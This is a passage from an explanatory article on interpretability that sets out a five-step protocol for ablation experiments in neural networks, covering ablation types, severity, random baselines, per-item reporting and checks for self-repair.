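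Pruning random weights or adding noise is more informative about a system's robustness than any of the gentler replacements. Faulty hardware won't replace a missing signal with its average, so the test should include the effects of pushing the network into an unfamiliar state. Even for weights, the replacement value can matter. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports that replacing weights with the average of their row or column made the damaged models' text more variable than replacing them with the overall average, which was almost zero.

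### A short protocol

The following steps would catch most of the errors described above.

1. Use at least two types of ablation, including one that keeps activations close to normal values. Zero ablation and resampling are a good pair. If only zero ablation has a large effect, measure the part's average activation before concluding that it carries important information, since it may be supplying a constant, as a super weight does.

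2. Test several severities. An experimenter can mix the original activation with its replacement instead of substituting it completely. A half-and-half mixture cuts the squared change to a quarter, so zero ablation of the activation with a mean of 5 would give 6.5 instead of 26. Plotting the whole curve shows whether two methods differ in kind or only in strength.

3. Compare the result with repeated random ablations of the same size. Li and Subramani also match the types of component, so that they don't compare a set of MLP layers with a set of attention heads. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88%, which sounds substantial until one learns that random units gave 5.82%. Beating random sets is a low bar, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every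 circuit beat all of its random sets. Parts that are important for a different task make a stricter control. Repeating the experiment on separately trained models helps too, since the effect of a lesion can depend on the training data, as it did in the model of animals and artefacts.

4. Report results for individual items, including those the intact model gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the hand-found name circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right. But it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. In a later test, Zhang and colleagues restored some of the omitted attention heads at particular positions, which raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% with almost no loss elsewhere. A higher share isn't always a better explanation, though, because a circuit that simply makes more mistakes will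 match more of the model's errors by chance.

5. Check for self-repair by measuring the effect both with later components free to respond and with them held at their undamaged values. The difference can be large: Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up about 70% of a loss.
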